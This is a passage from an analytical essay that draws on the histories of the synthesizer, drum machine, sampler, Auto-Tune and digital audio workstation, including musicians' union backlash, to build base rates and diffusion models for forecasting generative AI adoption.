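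Closures can also distort the adoption curve. If 60 of 100 studios have workstations and the other 40 close, adoption rises from 60 to 100 percent with no new purchases. The same can happen in any occupation where people who avoid a tool are more likely to leave, so a forecast for AI should include the number of users as well as their share.

### Does software spread faster?

The argument that software spreads faster than hardware rests on cheap copying. Yamaha had to build and ship every DX7, whereas a software company can supply a million extra users almost as easily as one. The table compares the two software cases with the three hardware ones. Its second starting point for timing uptake is the earliest version that suited ordinary users, which for Pro Tools means studios.

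| Tool | First sale | Usable, affordable version | Milestone | Years from first sale | Years from affordable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesizer | 1964 | 1981 | 1984: prominent in every American number one | 20 | 3 |
| Drum machine | 1959 | 1980 | 1986: more than half of the top fifteen hits | 27 | 6 |
| Sampler | 1979 | 1985 | 1988: 85% of charting hip-hop songs | 9 | 3 |
| Auto-Tune | 1997 | 1997 | 2008: nearly universal in pop, by reputation | at most 11 | at most 11 |
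| DAW | 1989 | 1991 | 2008: nearly universal in pop, by inference | at most 19 | at most 17 |

Auto-Tune was adopted faster than the synthesizer and the drum machine, but possibly more slowly than the sampler, when counted from first sale. Both programs appear to have been adopted more slowly than all three hardware tools when counted from an affordable version. Both results are uncertain because 2008 is only the date when a writer described the software as nearly universal, and it may have reached that point years earlier. The milestones also refer to different groups, and the sampler's covers a single genre.

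The time a tool takes to appear on a number one single is a fairer comparison, though a less informative one. By this measure, Roland's CR-78 drum machine was as fast as Auto-Tune. "Believe" topped the British chart the year after Auto-Tune's release, and Blondie's "Heart of Glass", which used the 1978 CR-78, was an American number one in 1979.

Copying software does little to speed its appearance in hits, because a few well-equipped producers make most of them. This is how the LinnDrum reached number one several times despite small sales. Even with copied software, early users had to buy hardware, such as the Macintosh and circuit boards that Pro Tools needed. Auto-Tune had an easier start because engineers who already owned such a system could add it as another program. Its adoption curve therefore depends partly on the workstation's, so the five music cases provide slightly less evidence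 than five independent ones would.

The case that software spread faster than hardware is stronger among amateurs. By 2004 every new Mac came with GarageBand, and by 2010 a consumer version of Auto-Tune cost as little as £80, according to BBC News. Amateurs who wanted a hardware synthesizer needed money and space for another instrument. But many people who receive a free music program may never open it, and sales figures exclude pirated copies.

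Generative AI resembles GarageBand in that most people already own a phone or computer that can reach a chatbot, and companies add AI features to programs that workers already use. Unlike both music programs, most AI tools run on the provider's computers. Someone could copy GarageBand and run it at no extra cost to Apple, but each request to one of these AI tools adds to the provider's costs.

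## Dating backlash and normalization

People who compare AI to older music tools usually point out that musicians opposed those tools and then got used to them. A forecaster needs to date both the opposition and the acceptance. These dates are easy to get wrong because one angry remark can be mistaken for the view of a whole profession, and because opposition often fades without anyone announcing it.

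### Coding a dispute

Backlash is organised or public opposition to a tool, and it can come from unions, critics, performers, courts or platforms. These steps turn a dispute into dates that a forecaster can set beside an adoption curve:

1. Record who objected, and at what level. A union branch can pass a motion, but it usually takes the national body to sign or cancel an agreement with employers.
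2. Record what they demanded. Most objectors want a ban, a quota, payment, or a label that tells listeners what they are hearing.
3. Date the first public act, such as a vote, strike, lawsuit or protest record. The peak is the year with the most such acts.
4. Find an event that closed the dispute. The objectors or their institutions must have done something observable, such as signing an agreement, admitting the tool's users as members or honouring its inventor. If they did nothing of the kind, leave the end date open.
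5. Note whether anyone had to obey. A ban that nobody enforces can't slow adoption, so it can't show whether a real one would.

The date of the closing event can also be used to date normalization, though it will tend to be late because institutions often act after most of their members have stopped arguing. Silence in the press is a worse marker, since reporters may have lost interest.

### The American union and the Moog

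By early 1969, according to a profile of Robert Moog in Time, his synthesizer had produced a fanfare for Westinghouse commercials and the theme that preceded CBS's colour programmes, and *Switched-On Bach*, recorded on a Moog, had sold nearly 150,000 copies. Commercials were steady work for session players, and that year their national union, the American Federation of Musicians, negotiated a contract that restricted the use of the Moog in them. Moog thought the union's officials had misunderstood the instrument and seemed to imagine that anyone could press a button marked "Jascha Heifetz" and get a great violinist.

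Digital Music Academy describes a brief ban on synthesizers, which ended when the union created a new professional category, "synthesizer player". The number of Moog records kept rising in 1969 and 1970, which fits a limit on one kind of work better than a general ban. The new category is a good marker for the end of the backlash because it made playing the synthesizer a job that the union represented, but its date is uncertain.

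The restriction could have contributed to the collapse in modular orders in 1970, since producers of commercial music were among Moog's best customers. But Pinch and Trocco attribute the collapse to buyers' failure to repeat Carlos's success, and there isn't enough evidence to separate the two causes.

### The London motion of 1982

In January 1982 the American singer Barry Manilow toured Britain with synthesizer players in place of the orchestra from his previous tour. On 23 May the Central London Branch of the British Musicians' Union passed a motion against synthesizers, drum machines and any electronic device "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments". MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths* takes this wording from a book by the journalist Dylan Jones, who adds that members imagined West End orchestra pits full of technicians. According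 to *His Master's Voice*, an article for home-computer users from the same period, the motion covered recording sessions and live performances.

Later writers often describe this vote as a ban by the whole union. The best evidence against that reading comes from *Negotiating needletime* (Cloonan, 2016), which is based largely on the BBC's archives. Cloonan, who co-wrote the union's history, was correcting the scholar Richard Witts, who had written that the union opposed the synthesizer in the early 1980s. Cloonan replies that one branch meeting discussed the idea and that it never became official policy. "Discussed" slightly understates what happened, since the branch voted, but his point about policy is correct.

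Duxson (2022) agrees in *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* that the motion was never official, and adds that the union's executive committee passed a "much more nuanced resolution" in November. MusicRadar calls the November resolution a ban and says the union lifted it in 1997. Duxson also writes that the union lifted a ban in the late 1990s, which contradicts the statement that there was no official ban. The union began admitting DJs at about that time, and the two events may have been confused. MusicRadar looked for cases of enforcement and found none.

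John Morton, the union's general secretary, gave his own account in One Two Testing's *Overtones* (1985). If Frank Sinatra played the Albert Hall with three synthesizers, he said, musicians from the previous Sinatra concert would complain at once, but "that doesn't represent a policy on synthesisers". The union cared about staffing, and if a job was worth ten people, Morton wanted ten people on it. He had never heard anyone object to a musician creating a string quartet on a Fairlight, but an arranger who hired two string players and a synthesizer to avoid paying a full section could expect trouble. The union had apparently never written this distinction down.

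The demand for a ban therefore began and peaked in May 1982, came from one branch, and ended at national level that November. It was still easy to mistake for the union's position. Williamson and Cloonan (2016) note in *Players' Work Time* that between a third and a half of members lived in London and that the Central London Branch was for many years the most important one. The motion also divided the membership, and some synthesizer players, many of them union members, briefly formed a rival body called the Union of Sound Synthesists.

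However, November 1982 is too early a date for normalization. The Christian Science Monitor's *Synthesizers* covered a 1983 conference where serious synthesizer players still felt they had to insist that they were not mere technicians. A year later, the synthesizer was prominent in every American number one. Musicians were using it in almost all hit records while some of them were still defending it.

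### Drum machines

The London motion also named drum machines, and the argument about them inside the union lasted longer. By late 1985 attention had turned to them, and One Two Testing described the executive committee's views as "many and various". Morton seemed to expect drummers to become programmers, and he already counted LinnDrum operators among the union's session players.

No event clearly marks the end of the backlash against the drum machine. The closest is when the British musicians' union admitted DJs in the 1990s. Williamson and Cloonan interpret this decision as recognition that technology had turned DJs, whom the union once saw as displacing musicians, into musicians. By then many of these DJs were producing their own tracks, and dance producers relied on programmed drums. This evidence suggests that normalization came some time between 1985 and 1997, a range too wide to be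 much use as a data point.

### Auto-Tune

Performers and critics, rather than a union, led the opposition to Auto-Tune. They objected to the audible effect but could not make anyone stop using it. At the Grammy Awards in February 2009, the band Death Cab for Cutie wore blue ribbons in protest. That June the rapper Jay-Z released "D.O.A. (Death of Auto-Tune)", and in 2010 *Time* magazine put the software on a list of the fifty worst inventions.

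The backlash made no visible difference to the charts. When Jay-Z released "D.O.A.", the American number one was "Boom Boom Pow" by the Black Eyed Peas, whose vocals use Auto-Tune heavily. "D.O.A." peaked at number 24. Both sides won Grammys in January 2010. Jay-Z won a rap award for "D.O.A.", and Jamie Foxx and T-Pain won an R&B award for "Blame It", which they sang through Auto-Tune.

The hostility continued after that point, although a forecaster reading the press would probably have dated the end of the dispute to about then. In the Netflix series *This Is Pop* (2021), T-Pain recalled a flight in 2013 on which the singer Usher told him that he had ruined music for real singers. He said the conversation started a four-year depression. The public learned of this episode only eight years after the flight.

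The clearest sign that the backlash had ended is the Technical Grammy that the Recording Academy gave Andy Hildebrand in 2023, 14 years after the backlash peaked and 26 years after Auto-Tune went on sale. The audible effect probably became normal earlier, perhaps in the late 2010s. Engineers use quiet correction widely, but it is not fully normalized because artists still tend to hide it.

### Before or after takeoff

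The table applies the coding steps to the four disputes.

| Dispute | Objector and demand | Began | Closing event | Stage of adoption at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moog, United States | national union; limits on commercial work | 1969 | new union category, date uncertain | few instruments sold; mass market still a decade away |
| Synthesizer, Britain | one union branch; ban | 1982 | national resolution, 1982 | spreading fast; peak in American number ones came in 1984 |
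| Drum machine, Britain | one union branch; ban | 1982 | none clear; DJs joined by 1997 | about 13% of the biggest American hits |
| Auto-Tune, United States | performers and critics; stop using the effect | 2009 | inventor's Grammy, 2023 | near-universal as a hidden tool, fashionable as an effect |

Opposition began before takeoff in one of the four cases, during takeoff in two and after takeoff in the other. It began 5 years after the first sale for the Moog, 23 years after for the drum machine (counting from Wurlitzer's Sideman) and 12 years after for Auto-Tune, so a tool's age is a poor guide to when people will object.

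The gap between a prominent success and the objection is much more regular. The American restriction came within about a year of *Switched-On Bach*, and the London vote came four months after Manilow's tour. Death Cab for Cutie protested less than three months after Kanye West's *808s & Heartbreak*. A backlash seems to begin when people notice a tool they think will harm them. The cases are few, though, and historians are more likely to remember protests with famous triggers. According to MusicRadar, the British union had also tried to stop the use of the Mellotron in the 1960s, so opposition to keyboards that imitated strings is older than the table suggests.

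The digital audio workstation has no row in the table because it provoked no comparable campaign. MusicRadar jokes that the union missed the rise of the computer in music. Yet the workstation probably took work from commercial studios. How strongly people protest against a tool is therefore weak evidence of how much it will change an industry.

Of these technologies, only the Moog lost orders right after opposition began, and that fall has another good explanation. After the London motion, drum machines kept spreading through the American charts and American synthesizer sales kept growing. Mauch's data suggest that British producers did not turn away from machine rhythms in the 1980s either. Songs with audible Auto-Tune were still topping the charts after the protests of 2009.

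Nobody enforced the London motion, and nobody could have enforced Jay-Z's single, so these results show only that unenforced opposition had no measurable effect. To estimate the effect of enforced opposition, a forecaster has to look at older disputes about recorded music.

### Restrictions that held

The first big campaign against recorded music failed. After *The Jazz Singer* (1927), cinemas began to replace their orchestras with soundtracks. In 1929 the American Federation of Musicians responded with newspaper advertisements showing robots menacing classical ensembles, but cinemas went on installing sound. Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music* puts the campaign's cost at $9 million in 2025 dollars. Williamson and Cloonan argue that the British union learned from the talkies that opposition alone achieved little. The union turned to controlling how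 employers used a technology and claiming part of the profit.

The American union had more success when its members could withhold their work. Its president, James Petrillo, was a trumpeter who had led the Chicago local since 1922, according to 99% Invisible's *The Day the Music Stopped*. On 1 August 1942 the union's members stopped making commercial records, but singers, most of whom did not belong to the union, kept recording without them. Decca settled in September 1943, while the record companies RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944. President Roosevelt appealed to Petrillo without success, which Leiter (1953) covers in a chapter of *The Musicians and Petrillo* subtitled "Roosevelt Couldn't End That One".

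For 27 months the ban did slow adoption, at least for new instrumental recordings. But the union wanted payment, and recording resumed after the companies agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians for free concerts. The union's limits on broadcasting did not last either. Congress passed a law against them in 1946, and Talbott (1961) found in *A Study of Some of the Policies and Practices* that by 1948 the union had given up nearly all of them, by choice or by force.

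In Britain the union helped to limit recorded music on the radio for decades. From 1935 Phonographic Performance Limited, a company owned by the record labels, licensed the BBC to play records for a fixed number of hours a week, an allowance broadcasters called needletime. In 1941 each BBC station could play records for 21 hours a week. In 1946 the union and the company agreed to reduce the hours, and the next contract cut the Home Service, one of the BBC's national stations, from 30 hours to 20 by its third year, about the same as a station had in 1941.

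The union was not a party to the BBC's contracts, but Cloonan explains that it had power because the BBC and the labels both needed its members, and the labels feared a British version of Petrillo's strike. The BBC also shared much of the union's preference for live music until at least the mid-1960s.

From 1964, pirate stations on ships played pop records around the clock, showing how much demand the limits were holding back. When the BBC opened Radio 1 in 1967 to replace them, it had only seven extra hours of needletime a week to share between Radio 1 and Radio 2, so dance orchestras played cover versions of the hits and DJs talked to fill the gaps. Commercial stations, which began in 1973, could play records for up to nine hours a day but had to spend at least 3 percent of their advertising revenue on live music. By the mid-1980s the BBC was paying about £5 million a year for 162 hours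 of needletime a week across its main stations. The system lasted until 1988, when the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, the competition regulator, condemned it.

Needletime restricted the use of records on British radio for 53 years, counting from 1935, although the limits loosened during the last 30. A forecaster in 1950 who assumed that opposition always collapses would have badly underestimated how long British radio would take to fill up with records.

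The union also tried to stop its members recording library music, the stock pieces that publishers license to film and television producers. It ended its agreements with publishers in 1962 and declared a total embargo in 1965. *Under suspicion* (Roy, 2023) reconstructs this embargo from the union's archive. Publishers moved their sessions to Cologne, Munich and Brussels, while other sessions continued secretly in London. At KPM, a leading publisher, musicians recorded in a basement and made up an excuse if Don Smith, the union official they called Dr Death, walked in.

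Broadcasters kept using the music, so the embargo mostly moved the work abroad. In 1976 the Central London Branch voted 85 to 1 that the executive should offer all publishers the terms it had already given one television company, and in July 1978 the union signed with the first three publishers. The same branch voted against synthesizers in 1982. Its members wanted to keep paid playing in London, and they judged technologies by whether they helped with that.

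Petrillo's strike and the needletime limits held because a few organisations controlled the supply. There were few record companies, the BBC had a monopoly of radio until 1973, and copyright let the labels refuse a licence. The library embargo was less effective because publishers could record in another country. Owners of old records had similar control over labels in the sampling cases, and a streaming service that bans AI music controls its own catalogue. But people could buy a drum machine and use it at home without permission from any such organisation.

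### Who lost work

The union's membership is a rough guide to how the talkies affected musicians. According to Cloonan, it fell 66 percent, from 19,753 in 1924 to 6,772 in 1934. Not everyone who left had lost a job, and the economy was in depression by the end of the period, but no later technology had a comparable effect on membership. It was 34,504 in 1974 and 37,637 in 1984, and One Two Testing put it at about 38,000 in 1985, three years after the London motion.

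The union did not check whether its members were earning anything from music, so that steady number should not reassure people who regard the 1982 vote as foolish, though it often has. Members had other reasons to pay their dues too. Musicians needed membership for most television work, and *Musicians as Workers* (Cloonan, 2014) mentions cheap instrument insurance and help with promoters who would not pay. By 2013 the union had 30,446 members, about a fifth fewer than in 1984. British unions as a whole lost half their members between 1979 and 2012.

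Losses among freelancers are hard to count because they get fewer bookings instead of being made redundant. According to a 2012 report for the union, only 10 percent of musicians had full-time salaried jobs and half had no regular employment. In a 1983 television debate, revisited in MusicRadar's *It's cheating if you like for somebody who can't play an instrument*, the futurist Ray Hammond said that many session drummers were out of work because of drum machines. His remark is plausible and dates from the period, but it doesn't establish how many drummers lost work.

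The 1978 library agreement set the fee for a three-hour session at £35 a player. Roy describes a London film session in 1968 that used about 28 musicians. At the 1978 library rate, a session of that size would have cost £980, against £35 for one keyboard player. Even if a synthesizer player needed three sessions to build up the parts, the publisher would have saved £875. Roy notes that synthesizers and home studios were already displacing orchestral library music when the agreement took effect, which meant many players regained the right to this work just as it was disappearing.

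New jobs also appeared. An agency that White described in *Sound On Sound* supplied programmers to recording sessions and preferred people who could also play an instrument. One of its programmers was a saxophonist. This supports Morton's guess that some players would retrain, but one programmer could do the work of a rhythm section, so the number of people in the studio could still fall.

The money unions won seldom went to the musicians who had lost bookings. Under the 1946 agreement, the British union received 12.5 percent of Phonographic Performance Limited's net income on behalf of session players. Poor record-keeping made the money hard to divide among them, and the union spent it on live music for the benefit of musicians in general. It lent money to Ronnie Scott's jazz club in 1981 and to the London Symphony Orchestra in 1982.

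Employers kept replacing musicians long after the argument over synthesizers had ended. In 2014 the National Theatre in London ended the contracts of five musicians in its play *War Horse* and used recorded music instead. The union fought the decision because it eliminated jobs, much the same position Morton had described in 1985.

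## Turning five histories into base rates

A base rate only makes sense if the dates for all five tools are comparable. In the table below, M marks a measured date, taken from a count of songs or a documented event, and J marks a judgment. Each percentage is a share of the group named under the tool, and the peak is the year with the highest known share.

| Tool and group | First sale | First affordable product | 10% | 50% | Peak | Backlash |
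|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesizer (American number ones) | 1964 M | 1981 J | 1976 J | 1982 J | 1984 M (100%) | 1969 M to 1982 J |
| Drum machine (15 biggest American hits) | 1959 M | 1980 J | 1982 M | 1986 M | 1995 M (80%) | 1982 M to 1997 J |
| Sampler (charting hip-hop) | 1979 M | 1985 J | 1986 J | 1987 J | 1993 M (94%) | 1991 M, still open |
| Auto-Tune (commercial pop vocals) | 1997 M | 1997 J | 2000 J | 2003 J | 2008 J | 2009 M to 2023 M |
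| DAW (professional pop production) | 1989 M | 1991 J | 1996 J | 2001 J | 2008 J | none |

Eight of the ten dates for reaching 10 and 50 percent are judgments. The other two are for the drum machine, the only tool with counts of hits from before, during and after its rise.

The synthesizer's dates are based on the assumption that it reached a tenth of number ones soon after the first polyphonic models of 1975, and half of them two years before the peak. The sampler's dates must fall in the short period between the first affordable models and McLeish's first count, for 1988. For Auto-Tune, 2003 is about halfway between its launch and 2008, when writers called it nearly universal. For the workstation, 2001 is the middle of the period when most professional producers probably switched. All these dates except the sampler's could be wrong by several years.

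### Medians and ranges

The next table turns the dates into years, counted from each of the two clock starts.

| Years from | Synthesizer | Drum machine | Sampler | Auto-Tune | DAW | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first sale to 10% | 12 | 23 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 to 23 |
| first sale to 50% | 18 | 27 | 8 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 to 27 |
| first sale to peak | 20 | 36 | 14 | 11 | 19 | 19 | 11 to 36 |
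| affordable product to 10% | −5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | −5 to 5 |
| affordable product to 50% | 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 1 to 10 |
| affordable product to peak | 3 | 15 | 8 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 3 to 17 |

The typical tool reached half of its group 12 years after its first sale, or 6 years after an ordinary user could afford it. The synthesizer's figure is negative because well-funded studios were already using synthesizers on hits before cheap ones appeared.

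The six-year median is fairly stable. Counting the synthesizer from the Minimoog in 1970 changes its figure from 1 year to 12 but leaves the median at 6. If Auto-Tune had reached half of pop vocals by 2000, though, the median would fall to 3. The median from first sale is less stable. Counting the sampler from the Mellotron in 1963 would raise that median from 12 years to 18.

The synthesizer and the drum machine had the longest gaps between first sale and an affordable product, and from there took 1 and 6 years to reach half of their groups. The workstation had a gap of only 2 years and then took 10. Early development seems to have shortened the later spread, but in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999) found that consumer durables with a longer wait between development and launch took longer to reach peak sales. The two results measure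 different intervals, and the pattern among the music tools probably comes from measuring uptake by hits, since a few well-equipped producers make most of them.

Backlash lasted zero years for the workstation, 13 for the synthesizer, 14 for Auto-Tune and at most 15 for the drum machine. The dispute over the sampler had lasted 35 years by 2026. The median is 14 years, but the synthesizer's figure combines an American dispute with a British one that lasted about six months.

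### What five cases can support

Suppose a sixth tool comes along and nothing marks it out in advance as likely to be faster or slower than the other five. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, meaning that their order on the list carries no information. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, proves that every ranking of exchangeable cases is then equally likely. The sixth tool therefore has a one-in-six chance of being the fastest of all six, and the same chance of being the slowest. In the other four positions it falls between the fastest and slowest of the earlier five. For n earlier cases, the chance of falling within their range is

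(n − 1) / (n + 1)

With five cases this is 4/6, so the sixth tool would have a 67 percent chance of taking between 1 and 10 years to reach half of its group after an affordable product appears. It would have a 17 percent chance of taking longer than 10 years, but the rule doesn't indicate how much longer.

The result doesn't require adoption times to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. But the number of cases caps the confidence it allows. An 80 percent range needs nine cases, and a 90 percent range needs 19. Anyone who states a narrower or more confident range from these five tools must be relying on other information, such as a model of how technologies spread.

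### Two models of the curve

The simplest such model is the logistic curve:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

F is the share that has adopted by time t, t₀ is the moment when half have adopted, and k sets the steepness. As adoption grows from 10 to 90 percent, the ratio of users to non-users rises from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so the 10–90 time is 4.39/k. In the invented wedding photographer example, the ratio tripled every two years, which gives k = 0.55 and a 10–90 time of eight years.

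Drum machines provide real data for testing a logistic forecast. Two of the fifteen biggest American hits of 1982 used a drum machine, and eight of the fifteen biggest of 1986 had machine-like timing. A logistic curve through those two points has a growth rate (k) of 0.50 per year and takes 8.8 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. It predicts 89 percent for 1990 and 99 percent for 1995, but the actual shares were 73 and 80 percent.

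One explanation is that adoption had a ceiling below 100 percent, since some rock and country acts kept their drummers. A tool's ceiling is hard to guess in advance. Albers (2004) recalls in *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* that T-Mobile once expected only business travellers to want mobile phones.

Alternatively, growth may be slower in the second half of the curve than in the first. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) compared the growth of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. The best-performing model was a Bertalanffy–Richards curve, an S-shape whose upper half need not mirror its lower half.

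The shape of a diffusion curve also depends on what is measured. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito examined about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that diffusion no longer follows a logistic curve once the data include how intensively people use a technology. The sampler fits this finding. In the early 1990s, hip-hop producers put fewer samples in each song, but hardly any stopped sampling.

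Marketing researchers usually prefer a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. It divides the causes of adoption in two. Some people adopt on their own initiative, at a rate p, and others imitate earlier adopters, at a rate q times the share who have already adopted:

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

The solution, as Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, write it, is

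F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

The classic average values are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. Albers attributes them to *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. With these values, people who have not yet adopted do so at a rate of about 3 percent a year at launch. Once half the group has adopted, the rate for the rest is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22 percent a year. Adoption reaches 10 percent after 2.3 years, 50 percent after 6.6 and 90 percent after 11.8.

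These figures are close to the medians of the music tools, which reached 10 percent two years after an affordable product and 50 percent after six. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the music dates are judgments, and a forecaster who expects an S-curve will tend to choose dates that fit one.

The average values of p and q also have problems. Van den Bulte and Lilien, in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations as more data came in. On average, a 10 percent rise in the observed number of adopters raised the estimate of p by about 15 percent and lowered q by about 10 percent. Fitting the model to a young product therefore tends to overstate imitation. Albers adds that p and q depend on each other, so their averages may not describe any real product. He recommends comparing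 descriptive facts such as the year of peak sales, which is one reason to use median dates here.

### Failures missing from the list

All five music tools succeeded, and forecasters seldom remember tools that failed. Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, list missing data on unsuccessful products as a recurring weakness of forecasting by analogy. Langrené and colleagues give the Dvorak keyboard layout of 1932 as an example of an unsuccessful product outside music. It never displaced QWERTY, even after computers removed the risk of jams that QWERTY was meant to prevent.

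Five kinds of electronic instrument found devoted players but never appeared on anywhere near half of any year's hits: the theremin (which the American company RCA began selling in 1929), the ondes Martenot, the guitar synthesizer, the wind synthesizer and Don Buchla's instruments. Counting them alongside the five successes gives a success rate of five out of ten.

If we count only the five successes, Laplace's rule gives the next tool a (5 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 86 percent, chance of spreading. Adding the five niche instruments as failures lowers this to (5 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 50 percent. With 20 failures instead of five, it would be 22 percent. There is no agreed catalogue of music tools that might have spread, so the estimate depends on how hard the forecaster looked for failures.

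The player piano is hard to classify because it sold well in the early twentieth century and then almost disappeared, so it would count as a success in 1920 but a failure in 1940.

Missing failures also affect the estimates of speed. A tool that takes 50 years to reach half of musicians will look like a niche product for most of that time, so few people will list it as a precedent. The medians therefore probably slightly overstate how fast tools spread.

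### One industry and one fall in chip prices

The synthesizer, the drum machine and the sampler all became affordable in the first half of the 1980s, as digital chips got cheaper. Auto-Tune needed the digital audio workstation, and both needed fast home computers. If chip prices had stayed high, several of these tools would have spread late or not at all. The same manufacturers also appear more than once, and three of the five rows rely on American charts.

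When cases resemble one another, each new one adds less information. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, then n cases are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating an average. With ρ = 0.5, the five tools are worth 1.7. Nobody can estimate ρ from five cases, but zero is hardly plausible.

The 4/6 rule can still hold when the cases are dependent. Kuchibhotla gives an example in which each case is the sum of an individual part and a part that all the cases share. These cases are dependent but still exchangeable. Another music gadget of the 1980s would have benefited from the same cheap chips, so the rule could still apply to it. Generative AI has its own conditions, including a public that already owns smartphones and companies that can change a web service overnight. Kuchibhotla also shows that exchangeability fails when the cases have different underlying averages.

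The chance that AI's adoption time lies within the range of the music tools would fall from 67 percent to about 47 percent if half of the variation in adoption times comes from shared conditions, AI has a separate set of conditions, and everything follows a bell curve.

### Choosing a class after the results are in

People who compare AI with the sampler or Auto-Tune already know that both succeeded. Hindsight also shaped the groups in the table. The sampler's row covers charting hip-hop, the genre in which sampling became nearly universal. Hypebot put the share of songs with samples at only a fifth of *Billboard*'s top 100 across all genres in 2018. If the row covered those songs, its cell for 50 percent would be blank.

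Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which class is used. Some regard this as a fatal flaw in the view that probabilities are frequencies. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that rival views have versions of the same problem, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. So a forecaster can't avoid it by calling the probability a personal opinion.

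The forecast depends on which music tools generative AI is compared to. Generative AI is software, and the two software tools took 6 and 10 years to reach half of their groups, an average of 8. But it also builds on other people's recordings and has led to lawsuits, like the sampler, which took 2 years. A forecaster who thinks AI resembles the instruments that replaced session players would look at the synthesizer and the drum machine, which took 1 and 6 years. Each choice is defensible, and the resulting forecasts for a tool released in late 2022 range from 2024 to 2030.

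*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion for people who make many predictions at once, such as a lender assessing thousands of loans. Statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for them, but can't solve it for a single case such as the spread of generative AI.

Critics sometimes call the resulting argument reference-class tennis, because each side keeps answering the other with its own favourite class. Freitas-Groff applies reference classes to the risk of human extinction from superhuman AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, and finds the objection informative but not devastating. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which one an extreme forecast depends on. That is a fair defence of reference classes as a starting point. In music, anyone who expects half of an occupation to adopt AI within a year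 or two is relying on the synthesizer or the sampler.

Hindsight is a problem for newer methods too. Vartanova and colleagues predicted the share of American adults with various consumer technologies in their households, using ratings of each product's usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use and social approval. They covered 65 technologies, predicting each from the others. A forecast based only on a product's age missed by 14.4 percentage points on average, and adding people's ratings cut the error to 12.0. With ratings from the AI model Claude Opus 4.7, it fell to 7.1. But the model produced its ratings in 2026, and its training data may have included information about which products had caught on. The ratings also failed to predict how ownership changed between 2022 and 2025, and a forecast of AI adoption needs to predict the speed of change.

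### How well analogies have worked

Forecasters have tested analogies in other fields, with modest results. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict decisions in eight conflicts. Experts without a set method were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Others listed analogies, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and matched each analogy's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived forecasts from their answers, and these were right 46 percent of the time. Accuracy was 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

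The procedure makes forecasters write down similarities before reaching an answer, which leaves less room for arguing over which comparison to use. But conflicts end in a few distinct ways, whereas the question with adoption is when it happens.

Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) ran a closer test in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*. They fitted Bass curves to 23 electronics products that reached the American market before 1995, such as fax machines and camcorders. They then used those curves to forecast yearly sales of 21 later products, including digital cameras and smartphones. The table shows the average error as a percentage of each product's average yearly sales.

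| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| the new product's own sales (impossible in advance) | 14% |
| the single best analogy, picked with hindsight | 30% |
| one analogy picked at random | 69% |
| all 23 analogies, averaged | 53% |
| published averages for consumer electronics | 69% or 103%, depending on the source |

Using several analogies was clearly better than using one, but adding more than five or six helped little. Five music tools are therefore a reasonable number for a central estimate, though too few for a confident range. Goodwin and colleagues found that matching products on 13 characteristics, including price and portability, did not clearly beat choosing them at random. Errors would have been larger in practice, because the test assumed that forecasters already knew each market's final size.

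Even the average of several analogies was biased, because imitation had become stronger. One of Goodwin and colleagues' methods, a regression on product characteristics, underestimated q, the imitation coefficient, by 0.26 on average for the later products. They suggest that the internet may have strengthened word of mouth. Adding 0.26 to the classic value of 0.38 would bring the halfway point of the Bass curve forward from 6.6 years to 4.7. All the music tools except Auto-Tune went on sale before 1995, so their medians may be too slow for a tool released in 2022.

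Wagenvoort and colleagues had far more cases and better results. Once a technology had reached 5 percent of its final level, their forecasts were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even decades ahead. But all 120 of their technologies are mature, so this class leaves out failures too. A forecaster in November 2022 would also have struggled to judge whether generative AI had reached that 5 percent.

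### Predictions frozen at November 2022

The following predictions use only the base rates, as a forecaster might have written them on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some hindsight remains, because the drum machine's dates come from a study of tempo that Carter and von Appen published in 2025. A forecaster in 2022 would have had to analyse the recordings to get those dates. The forecasts treat the dispute over Auto-Tune as still open, because its inventor did not receive his Grammy until 2023.

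Stating a probability for each prediction matters because experts are often overconfident about technology. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45 percent of them accurate, while Kahn and Wiener appear to have expected 90 to 95 percent. Some of their forecasts were also too vague to judge, so each forecast here names a group, a level and a date.

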